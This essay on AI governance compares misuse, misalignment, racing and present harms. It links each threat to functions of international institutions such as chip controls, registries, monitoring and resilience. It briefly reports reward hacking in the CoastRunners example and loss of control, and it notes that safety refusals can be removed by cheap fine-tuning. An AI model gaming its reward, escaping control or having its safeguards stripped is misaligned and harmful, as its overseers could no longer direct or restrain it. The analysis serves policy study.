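# How different AI threat models change which international institutional functions matter most

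## Threat models, institutional functions and the link between them

An artificial intelligence (AI) threat model describes who or what causes harm through AI, how, and at which point someone could stop it. An institutional function is a task that an international body performs, such as setting standards, checking that states keep their promises or paying for research. Both terms are used in the debate about how states should govern AI together. Some international bodies were already working on AI before 2023, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had published a set of AI principles. Around 2023, politicians, companies and researchers called for new organisations devoted to AI alone. Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 such proposals in *International AI Institutions*.

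Some proposals would create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Others would create a scientific panel, a fund for poorer countries, or a shared laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Politics and cost explain some of the disagreement, but much of it comes from the danger each author expects, because a body that suits one danger may be useless against another. For example, export controls on advanced chips may keep a weapon-maker from training a powerful model, but they do not help a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program.

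### Four threat models

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapon-making. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment, published in 2022, in which Fabio Urbina and three colleagues took a machine-learning model for finding new drugs, which normally penalised toxic molecules, and set it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. Misuse requires a person who intends harm, a capable model and the materials to act on the model's output, so possible points of intervention include access to the model, the sale of ingredients and the defences of likely victims. The danger also grows as dangerous capabilities spread to more actors, which is called proliferation.

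Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In a harmless early case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It outscored human players without finishing the race. In a far more capable autonomous system that acts in the world, the same kind of error could lead to loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. Prevention depends mostly on the developer, who can test the system before release, and on whoever can still switch it off.

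Race dynamics are competitive pressures that push states or companies to cut back on safety to stay ahead. The usual example is the contest between the United States and China. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, cited an expected 48 per cent rise in China's AI investment in 2025, to $98 billion, alongside $110 billion of private investment in the United States. The American figure leaves out public money, so the two are not directly comparable. Each side hopes for a system powerful enough to give it a strategic advantage that the other could not match, and people often cite that prospect when arguing against a slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that even a company that wants to develop AI safely cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards unless someone outside the company can enforce the promise. Racing does harm mostly by making other threats, such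 as an accident or a careless release, more likely. The place to intervene is between the competitors, through an arrangement that lets all of them slow down.

Present harms are harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, labour abuse and exclusion from its benefits. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to select childcare-benefit claims for fraud checks, and it counted lack of Dutch nationality against applicants. The authority wrongly ordered thousands of families to repay benefits, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. No attacker took part, and the software did roughly what its owners wanted. The officials who chose the system and the regulators who oversaw them were the people who could have stopped the harm.

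Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, distinguishes threats by whether a particular person or group could have stopped them. Misuse and accidents can both be traced to someone who could have averted the harm shortly before it happened, through better motives, more caution or more skill. With structural risks, nobody in particular is at fault. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, new forms of offensive warfare and climate change, and it is hard to name one person whose different choice would have prevented any of these. Racing is a structural risk in this sense, and so is much of the exclusion from AI's benefits. A licensing authority can withdraw a licence from someone who misuses a model, but it can do much less when every company in a race is behaving reasonably from its own point of view.

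### Eight functions and four institutions

Later authors most often start from the list of functions that Ho and colleagues drew up in 2023. The eleven authors, who came from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, sorted eight functions into two groups.

Four functions concern science and technology. An international body could conduct or support AI safety research, which aims to understand, measure and reduce both dangerous capabilities and unreliable behaviour. It could build consensus among states on AI's opportunities and risks. It could develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. Or it could distribute access to such systems, which includes developing the education, infrastructure and local businesses that people need to benefit much from access.

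The other four functions concern rules. A body could set safety norms and standards, and it could help governments and developers that lack the means to implement them. It could monitor compliance through audits, evaluations, certificates or licences. It could also control inputs by managing or tracking the models, data and compute (the chips and processing that train and run AI systems) that someone could use to build a dangerous system.

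Ho and colleagues describe four institutions that could carry out these tasks. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states adopt them and possibly monitor compliance; its precedents include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them, somewhat as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, would bring leading researchers together around large computing resources. For the control of inputs, they point to the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already had on chips and chip-making equipment.

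Their table sets the eight functions against four objectives and marks whether each function would serve each objective.

| Objective | Safety research | Consensus on risks and opportunities | Develop frontier AI | Distribute access | Set standards | Support implementation | Monitor compliance | Control inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading beneficial technology | No | Yes | Maybe | Yes | No | No | No | No |
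| Harmonising regulation | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ensuring safe development and use | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Managing geopolitical risk factors | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The row on geopolitical risk factors corresponds fairly well to race dynamics, and it is selective, with a firm "yes" only for monitoring and for control of inputs. The row on safe development and use is much less helpful. It has three entries of "yes", five of "maybe" and none of "no", so it rules nothing out. Ho and colleagues wrote it for misuse and accidents together, so a reader who fears terrorists and a reader who fears misaligned systems get the same eight answers. A ranking made by weighting the table's rows would also fail to separate these two threats.

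Ho and colleagues separate the two threats a little in the text around the table. They suggest that states might come to control inputs if progress in algorithms and hardware puts seriously harmful systems within reach of many actors, and they cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. This condition concerns proliferation, and so mainly misuse. They describe monitoring as necessary where states have reasons to undercut each other's commitments, a condition that concerns racing. They do not list functions separately for a world in which misuse dominates and one in which misalignment does.

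Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that scientists who met in Venice in 2024 warned that either loss of human control over AI or malicious use of it could be catastrophic. They drew the same conclusion from both dangers, that the world should recognise AI safety as a global public good. That conclusion is sensible for a public appeal, but it gives little help to someone deciding what a new organisation should do first.

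The table only partly covers present harms. It includes exclusion from benefits under spreading beneficial technology. Ho and colleagues mention bias and privacy, but as issues that governments and companies will have to handle domestically. Whether that is right depends on how far one thinks discrimination by software concerns other countries.

Maas and Villalobos group international institutions into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, international joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. Most of these have a counterpart among the eight functions. Emergency response does not, although it would be a high priority for someone who expects a loss of control. The review's suggested precedents for emergency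 response include the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

### How beliefs about AI direct effort

People can disagree about which functions matter even before they choose a threat, because they have different views of what kind of thing advanced AI will be. Dafoe distinguishes three. On the superintelligence perspective, the main challenge is a single AI agent, or a few, with vastly greater cognitive abilities than humans, which might emerge quickly through self-improvement. On the ecology perspective, there will be a large and varied population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Together they outperform people at important tasks without any one system taking over. On the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems could widen inequality, make surveillance cheaper,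 shift military power or unsettle nuclear deterrence.

Dafoe argues that the best allocation of effort depends on how much weight one gives each view. If the danger comes from superintelligence, and soon, a few groups will probably build the system that matters, so it makes sense to concentrate on improving those groups' safety expertise, organisation and culture. If the danger comes from an ecology of systems or from a general-purpose technology, it may be just as large but is spread over many more scenarios. Existing social institutions then do more to shape the outcome, and the work needs economists, lawyers and security specialists as well as AI researchers. Dafoe compares this with cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy, even though smoking is further back in the chain of causes.

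Dafoe was writing about research, policy influence and the growth of a field, for readers concerned with humanity's long-term future, so applying the argument to international institutions is an inference, though a natural one. Someone who holds the superintelligence view should favour functions that act on a few leading developers, such as evaluation, monitoring and safety research. Someone who holds the general-purpose-technology view should put more into common standards, adapting existing organisations, and helping countries that AI is about to disrupt. Dafoe gives weight to all three views and so recommends a broad portfolio, but warns that this makes it harder to set priorities.

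The three views do not line up neatly with the four threats, because racing matters on every view. Developers who race towards superintelligence have reason to cut corners on safety, and in Dafoe's account competition can erode other values, such as privacy or relative equality, in the same way when protecting them would reduce performance. So a view about the nature of AI helps to identify where effort should go, but the economics of public goods is more useful for deciding what form of cooperation would work.

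### Why the kind of risk selects the function

Economists call a good public when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from enjoying it. A stable climate is an example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A company that makes its systems safer bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing. Companies and states therefore tend to spend too little on safety and wait for others to act.

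A national government can tax people to pay for public goods, but there is no world government to do the same for global ones. In the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett argues that whether states supply a global public good therefore depends on the nature of the good, the differences between the countries concerned, and the design of the institution. Policymakers can choose only the institution, and a design that works for one good can fail for another, so one should identify the type of good before choosing the function.

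Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* distinguishes five types. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the long-term future of AI, reproduced his scheme, and the table below condenses it.

| Type of good | Supply depends on | Examples | Shared financing needed? | Enforcement difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The smallest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
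| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or one group of states | Asteroid defence, knowledge | When states supply it collectively | Not normally |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Climate change mitigation, ozone layer protection | Yes, with industrialised countries helping developing ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, nuclear test bans | No | Yes |
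| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time, for oil tankers | No | No, once enough states take part |

To illustrate the difference, suppose five states have safeguard levels of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2, and an international fund can pay for three more units.

If safety is a weakest-link good, the world's supply equals the lowest state's level, which is 2. All three units should go to that state, which raises supply to 5. Spending the money on any other state changes nothing. If safety depends on the single best effort, supply equals the highest level, which is 9. The units should go to the leading state, which raises supply to 12. Giving them to a state at level 8 would raise supply only to 11, and giving them to the lowest state would leave supply at 9, because that state would reach only 5. If safety is an aggregate-effort good, supply equals the sum of all levels,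 which rises from 34 to 37 wherever the fund spends the money, so the fund can choose the cheapest place.

The functions the budget should pay for therefore depend on the rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the fund should build capacity and help with implementation in the lagging state, and someone has to monitor all five states to identify it. Under the best-effort rule, the fund should finance research at the leading site and then spread the results. Under the aggregate rule, the hard part is agreeing on who pays how much.

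Extra safeguards do not produce mutual restraint or coordination. States with strong safeguards can still race one another. To restrain themselves, they need an agreement on what none of them will do and a way to check that the others comply. To coordinate, they need a forum where they can choose a common rule.

Real cases rarely follow one rule exactly. *Transnational Public Goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) studies two intermediate types. The smallest contribution counts most for a "weaker-link" good and the largest counts most for a "better-shot" good, but in both cases the other contributions still add something. If, for illustration, supply in the five-state case is half the lowest level plus half the average, it begins at 4.4. Giving three units to the last state raises it to 6.2, while giving them to the leading state raises it to 4.7. Helping the last state is still the priority, but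 money spent elsewhere now raises supply too. The calculation assumes that a unit of safeguards costs the same everywhere and that the last state wants the help, and neither is likely to be quite true.

### Which type each threat resembles

Preventing misuse comes closest to a weakest-link good. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts defence against bioterrorism in this class, because a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. Likewise, an attacker can take a dangerous model from whichever holder guards it worst. The functions that suit this kind of good are minimum standards, help for those who cannot meet them, and monitoring. Barrett also predicts that states left alone are likely to underspend on prevention and to spend more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. This is because each state gains only a fraction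 of the global benefit from preventing an attack and cannot rely on the others to prevent one. If the same holds for AI, states will fund some resilience (the ability to withstand harmful uses) without much prompting, and international bodies will be needed more for prevention.

Preventing misuse is an imperfect fit for the weakest-link category, partly because so few countries host frontier developers. For the newest capabilities, the weakest link is the worst-guarded of a handful of companies, and safeguards in countries without frontier developers matter less until the capability spreads. Policy against misuse can also aim at more than one kind of good. In Barrett's scheme, securing nuclear materials is a weakest-link good, while non-proliferation depends on mutual restraint. Guarding a model against theft resembles securing nuclear materials. An agreement among leading states not to sell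 or publish dangerous models resembles non-proliferation, and it depends more on a treaty among suppliers than on help for countries with weak safeguards.

Misalignment is closest to the single-best-effort type. AI Impacts put the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe, taken in isolation, in this class. If one team finds a reliable method, everyone can use it, as happened with the polio vaccines, which an American charity paid for and the whole world adopted. Barrett gives a condition for when such a good needs an international body. If the state that gains most would benefit by more than the breakthrough costs, it will probably pay by itself. If the cost is greater than that state's benefit but smaller than the combined benefits of all states, the good is worth having but no state will buy it alone, so they must pool their money. Barrett's example of pooling is CERN. The case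 for an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN therefore depends partly on which of these cases alignment research falls into. If the leading state would pay anyway, an international body would do more good by spreading the results than by financing the work.

Safety methods must be adopted as well as discovered. A polio vaccine is a best-effort good, but eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, since a single country that fails to eliminate the disease can undo the work of the rest. Alignment may divide in the same way, because one team can find a method that a developer elsewhere declines to use. Blomquist and colleagues put fundamental technical advances under single best effort, and basic safety capabilities and monitoring under weakest link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They also doubt that research results would always spread freely. Better methods for interpreting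 models could improve oversight but could also help someone build more powerful systems, so a state that fears its rivals may keep a safety advance to itself. The knowledge would then no longer be a public good in practice.

Racing is the clearest case of mutual restraint. AI Impacts classed it that way, along with the temptation for one country to keep the benefits of superintelligence for itself. The article assumed that governments would lead development, though it noted that industry led at the time. Companies still lead, which adds a second set of competitors to restrain. The incentives resemble those in Barrett's example of two countries polluting a shared lake. Both are better off if both stop than if neither does, but each would most like the other to stop alone. An agreement holds only if each side can threaten a punishment that is severe enough to deter the other and that it would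 actually carry out. Barrett finds this easiest with two parties and harder as their number grows, because punishing one defector then hurts a larger group of cooperators. In this respect, a race that two countries dominate is easier to settle than climate change.

Whether a race has this structure depends on what the racers believe about misalignment. Barrett makes a similar distinction for disease eradication. If the last country gains by eliminating a disease once all others have done so, the countries only need to coordinate; if it does not gain even then, they face a prisoners' dilemma and need enforcement. In AI, a government has a reason to rush ahead while others hold back if it expects the winner to control its system. If it instead expects a rushed system to escape everyone's control, including its own, it has no such reason and mainly needs assurance that the others see the danger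 too. Two people who both consider racing the main threat could therefore reasonably want different institutions, one with inspectors and sanctions, the other with shared science and good communication. Restraint also has a drawback, because a race may bring beneficial AI sooner, as de Neufville (2021) notes in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*.

Present harms fit the scheme worst. Common standards for auditing hiring software, for example, look like a coordination good, similar to the aviation rules that let pilots and air traffic controllers understand each other. But nobody loses much from a shared aviation language, while a strict rule against discrimination imposes costs on some firms and offends some governments. Maas and Villalobos cite von Ingersleben's finding that technical experts from rival powers readily work together on technical AI standards, but that governments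 are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. Wider access to AI looks more like aggregate effort, since each contribution to training and infrastructure adds to the total and Barrett's scheme has richer countries help to pay. But as Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge, computing power, funding and skilled people are scarce, and whoever holds them can keep others out. An extra data centre in one poor country therefore does not by itself serve another.

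Anomaly (2009) raised a deeper objection in a review of Barrett's book. Barrett had argued that protecting human rights is a global public good because people everywhere suffer in sympathy with the victims. Anomaly replied that, by this reasoning, covering up massacres would prevent that suffering just as well, and perhaps more cheaply. People also disagree about what violates a right, so they do not all count its protection as a benefit. A similar point applies to an algorithm that discriminates within one country's borders. Foreign governments may have good reasons to act against it, but these are reasons of justice or law and do not depend on the harm reaching anyone abroad.

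## Misuse and proliferation: controlling supply and monitoring use

People who regard misuse as the main danger usually put control of inputs first among the eight functions, because there are many possible attackers and nobody can list them in advance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe if AI systems with the skills of a capable hacker or virologist spread widely. A government can threaten another state with retaliation, but it cannot threaten a group it has not identified, so it has to act before the group gets the system.

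National law is not enough to prevent misuse. Prevention is close to a weakest-link good, because an attacker can go to whichever country checks its customers least. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls a country that offers computing power without safeguards a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

An agreement among all the countries that might become havens would be very hard to reach, but only a few countries make the key inputs. Many steps in the production of advanced AI chips each depend on one to three companies, and Belfield places the important ones in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield and colleagues estimate that only about one in 400,000 of all chips is of this kind. A few governments could therefore control these chips without restricting ordinary electronics, and their decisions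 would bind everyone who wants to train a frontier model.

This argument has a gap because the scarce input is chips, but the danger comes from models. An attacker does not need thousands of chips if someone who has them will rent out, sell or give away the finished model. Most of the difficulties with supplier controls stem from this gap.

### The nuclear precedent

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then began to meet, and in 1978 they published common rules for nuclear exports. The group now has 48 member governments. It has no treaty or inspectors. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods and on conditions of sale, and each government grants or refuses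 licences under its own law. For the most sensitive goods, a buyer without nuclear weapons must normally let a separate agency, the IAEA, inspect all its nuclear activities.

AI chips are in one respect easier to control. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods on the group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, far more than many steps in chip production. The nuclear record also shows that a single country outside the group can become a source of sensitive parts. In the early 2000s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network ordered centrifuge parts for Libya from a factory in Malaysia, a non-member country.

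Nuclear export controls and AI chip controls differ more in their membership than in the goods they cover. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group because, like the United States, it didn't want more countries to have the bomb. The AI chip controls began in October 2022 as a largely American measure, mainly to limit what China could buy or build, and allies joined later. Controls designed to hold back a rival state may not work well against terrorists, who could buy from either side.

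### How supplier controls work

An export licence is a government's permission to sell a listed item to a particular buyer. Case-by-case approval is slow, so since 2007 the United States has let some pre-approved buyers receive listed goods under a general authorisation, provided they accept monitoring. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) traces later changes in American policy on AI chips. A January 2025 rule capped the computing power that companies and countries could accumulate, but the government withdrew it in May. In August the government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, which suggests that preventing misuse was, at most, one of several aims.

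A chip registry would track advanced chips after a licensed sale. Each chip would have a unique number, and makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer until the chip was destroyed. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last registered holder would be held responsible for a missing chip, which would give every company in the chain a reason to check its customers. Auditors could check chips at random instead of counting them all, because training a frontier model takes so many chips that random checks would probably reveal a diversion.

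Auditors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded query and timing the response. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

Someone who cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. Know-your-customer checks, which banks already use against money laundering, would require cloud providers to identify their customers. Belfield also proposes that large providers report their data centres and any very large foreign computing jobs to the government.

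Theft bypasses all of these controls. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for weights. A company at the third level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need stronger security to keep out a state's intelligence service. No AI company had reached the third level when Belfield was writing in 2024.

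When a model stays on the developer's own machines, the developer can record requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. This monitoring is the control closest to the crime, and it can catch a customer who passed every earlier check. It stops working once people can run the model on their own computers.

### A Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal combines these tools with an inspectorate. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states face restrictions on nuclear imports if they do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. The agency would write the standards, monitor compliance and help countries gain access to AI. A country that lost access to the chips could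 regain it by complying.

Belfield suggests building the agreement in stages. Members would begin with the registry, then add audits and a continuous record of who is responsible for each chip. Next they would require security features on the chips. One feature limits how fast chips exchange data, so that nobody can join large numbers of them into a training cluster. Another is a small extra processor that slows or stops the chip unless it receives a regularly renewed digital certificate. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last stage.

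Countries would have an incentive to join Belfield's scheme because chips go out of date quickly. A country that stockpiled them would fall behind within a few years or even months, so suppliers would keep their bargaining power after the first sale. Countries with strict rules at home would also want to join to stop havens from undercutting them. Ho and colleagues list control of inputs and monitoring of compliance as separate functions, but in Belfield's scheme controlling inputs makes monitoring possible, because access to chips persuades governments to admit inspectors.

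Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks. Controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need less computing. Belfield replies that the existing export controls already do this, and that assessments at the time found little smuggling. Like the NPT, the agreement would divide the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not, and large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent this division. China might see the agreement as hostile, although it would offer China a way to regain access, which the current controls do not.

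Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely than a universal one. That may be realistic for chips, but it would leave a large gap in preventing misuse, because China supplies some of the world's most capable freely available models. Including China would require each side to verify what the other was doing, a problem mainly associated with racing.

### Falling costs and fixed thresholds

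Governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, so several have used the amount of computing in a training run as a warning sign. Belfield reports that by 2024, 10^26 arithmetic operations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

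A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will need C divided by g^t operations after t years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate in which g is about three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on a single scale and found faster improvement, about sixfold a year. The table shows how each rate would reduce the operations needed for a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 now.

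| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold improvement | Operations needed, sixfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

At the sixfold rate, the requirement falls below the European threshold after about 15 months and to less than half a per cent of the original figure after three years. Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to roughly $210,000 in three years.

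These are averages, and a particular dangerous skill could become cheaper faster or slower than average. A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep catching the same capability, but it would then have to monitor more and more developers, most of them harmless.

Training methods could also start to improve faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the improvements come largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. Belfield warned in 2024 that significant algorithmic improvements would make all four of the paper's proposals much less compelling.

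Chip controls may still slow a large developer, because with fewer chips it can run fewer experiments. But the faster methods improve, the less accurately the size of a training run indicates how dangerous a model is.

### Models that anyone can download

Training costs matter little to an attacker who can download a finished model. Gomes cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which worked under severe restrictions on hardware exports. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that rivalled leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. Such models have also become easier to run. In February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family included compressed versions for people's own computers, with official installation instructions.

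A developer who wants to limit misuse can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Filtering the data is probably harder to undo, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, while refusals are very easy to remove. Gomes cites experiments by Qi and colleagues, who in 2024 undid a model's safety training with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. They did this through OpenAI's paid service, so closed models are vulnerable too if the developer lets customers retrain them. But the developer of a closed model can see the customer and withdraw the service, which is not possible once people have copied the model file.

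Rules based on computing power also fail to cover this kind of retraining. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's obligations only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing a model's refusals takes too little computing to reach any computing threshold.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as the main answer to misuse and would prioritize resilience instead.

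Part of the argument is that a model can lack the information needed to distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones. For example, an attacker who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might collect facts from social media, have a model write a friendly email and then use the stolen password. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect the employee whether a person or a model wrote the message.

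Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could enforce nonproliferation, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments would have to adopt harsher and harsher measures to achieve the same effect. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight Institute, 2026), they point out that nuclear controls could rely on a physical material that is hard to obtain, enriched uranium. They think export controls on chips are a modest and defensible way to keep a technological lead, but expect them to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones.

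Restriction could also make society more fragile. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on those models, and one flaw will affect all of those products at once. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so far because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to find such flaws. A country that relied on keeping models secret would be badly prepared if one leaked.

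The 2026 essay adds the objection that restrictions on release limit the liberty of companies and users who have done nothing wrong, before any harm has occurred. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled those controls back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to state where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models or require approval for every release.

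Their alternative depends on defenders also having good AI. Google, for example, has used language models to improve automated testing of open-source software and found flaws that earlier methods missed. In biology, their approach would focus on the materials and equipment an attacker needs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures work equally well whether the attacker learned from an AI or a textbook.

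This case is stronger for some threats than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that automated discovery of software flaws tends to favour the defender. A year later they were more cautious, accepting that AI might temporarily tip the balance towards attackers, as early internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies were at real risk. A software company can test its product with the attacker's tools before release, but a small hospital may have nobody to install the repair.

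Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on their threat model, but not on AI progress being slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and that open releases, which they favour for the sake of resilience, could make one harder to control. A reader who fears escaped AI systems more than terrorists could accept most of their reasoning about misuse and still want nonproliferation controls.

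### Can restriction make things worse?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a related argument for countries that cannot train frontier models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. For most other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to run AI under their own control. If wealthy states restrict downloadable models and offer nothing in return, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI, and the restrictions might not reduce risk proportionately.

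Gomes supports this with the US Justice Department's December 2025 announcement that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case proves that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but to judge whether restriction had backfired, one would also need to know how many chips the controls kept from their intended buyers. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden AI tools, but employees breaking company rules is weak evidence about people who want to build weapons. The claim that restriction shifts some activity out of sight is well supported, but the claim that it may undermine safety overall remains a plausible hypothesis.

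Gomes's remedy is closer to Belfield's than the two papers' titles suggest. Weights could circulate freely, but new chips would carry tamper-resistant modules. The modules would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations so that nobody could copy them unnoticed, and report regularly to an oversight authority. An international body like the IAEA would set the rules and investigate anomalies. To prevent abuse, several parties would have to agree before anyone could disable a chip, and regional bodies would do some of the checking.

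This approach still controls supply and depends on the same few manufacturers. Unlike an export ban, it would let buyers who are not allies obtain chips if they accept supervision. It has the same weakness as a ban, however, because Gomes notes that older chips would go on working for years with few or no such safeguards and that people can already run small models on consumer hardware. A record of large training runs would not reveal someone who modifies a downloaded model on an old machine.

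Gomes accepts that licences, export controls and limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but objects to using them without a supervised alternative.

### What a delay is worth

Hendrycks and colleagues, who combine nonproliferation with deterrence between states and with economic and military competitiveness, argue that nonproliferation allows time to build resilience. On this view, imperfect controls are useful even if capabilities eventually spread. Existing capabilities become cheaper as training costs fall, but new dangers are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, where a delay gives defenders a chance to prepare.

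The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Suppose an advanced closed model acquires a new hacking skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in September. The eight-month delay prevents a great deal of harm if software companies get early access, repair their products in two months and persuade most customers to install the repairs in another four. It prevents very little at a hospital that needs five years to replace its vulnerable equipment. The two camps therefore disagree partly about measurable facts, such as the lag between closed and open models and the time each sector needs to adapt.

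A US executive order, discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, already tries to use such a delay. It asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded a rumoured early version of the idea as a relatively mild intervention that could help defenders if the government did it well.

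Their 2026 essay replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who is less confident than they are that defenders will know what to prepare for. AI systems acquire abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and Thompson thinks this justifies government restrictions on what companies may sell. It is hard to build resilience against an unknown attack, but it is also hard for a licensing authority to decide which models to hold back without knowing what attacks they might enable.

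Governments can control dangerous capabilities and build resilience to them at the same time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that states responded to nuclear weapons with non-proliferation and arms control agreements, and with large investments in science and defence. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Launch* argues that AI safety researchers have focused too much on nonproliferation and neglected solutions that assume dangerous capabilities will spread quickly. If so, extra money or attention would probably do more good on resilience than on controls, even if the controls are worth keeping.

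### What resilience needs from international bodies

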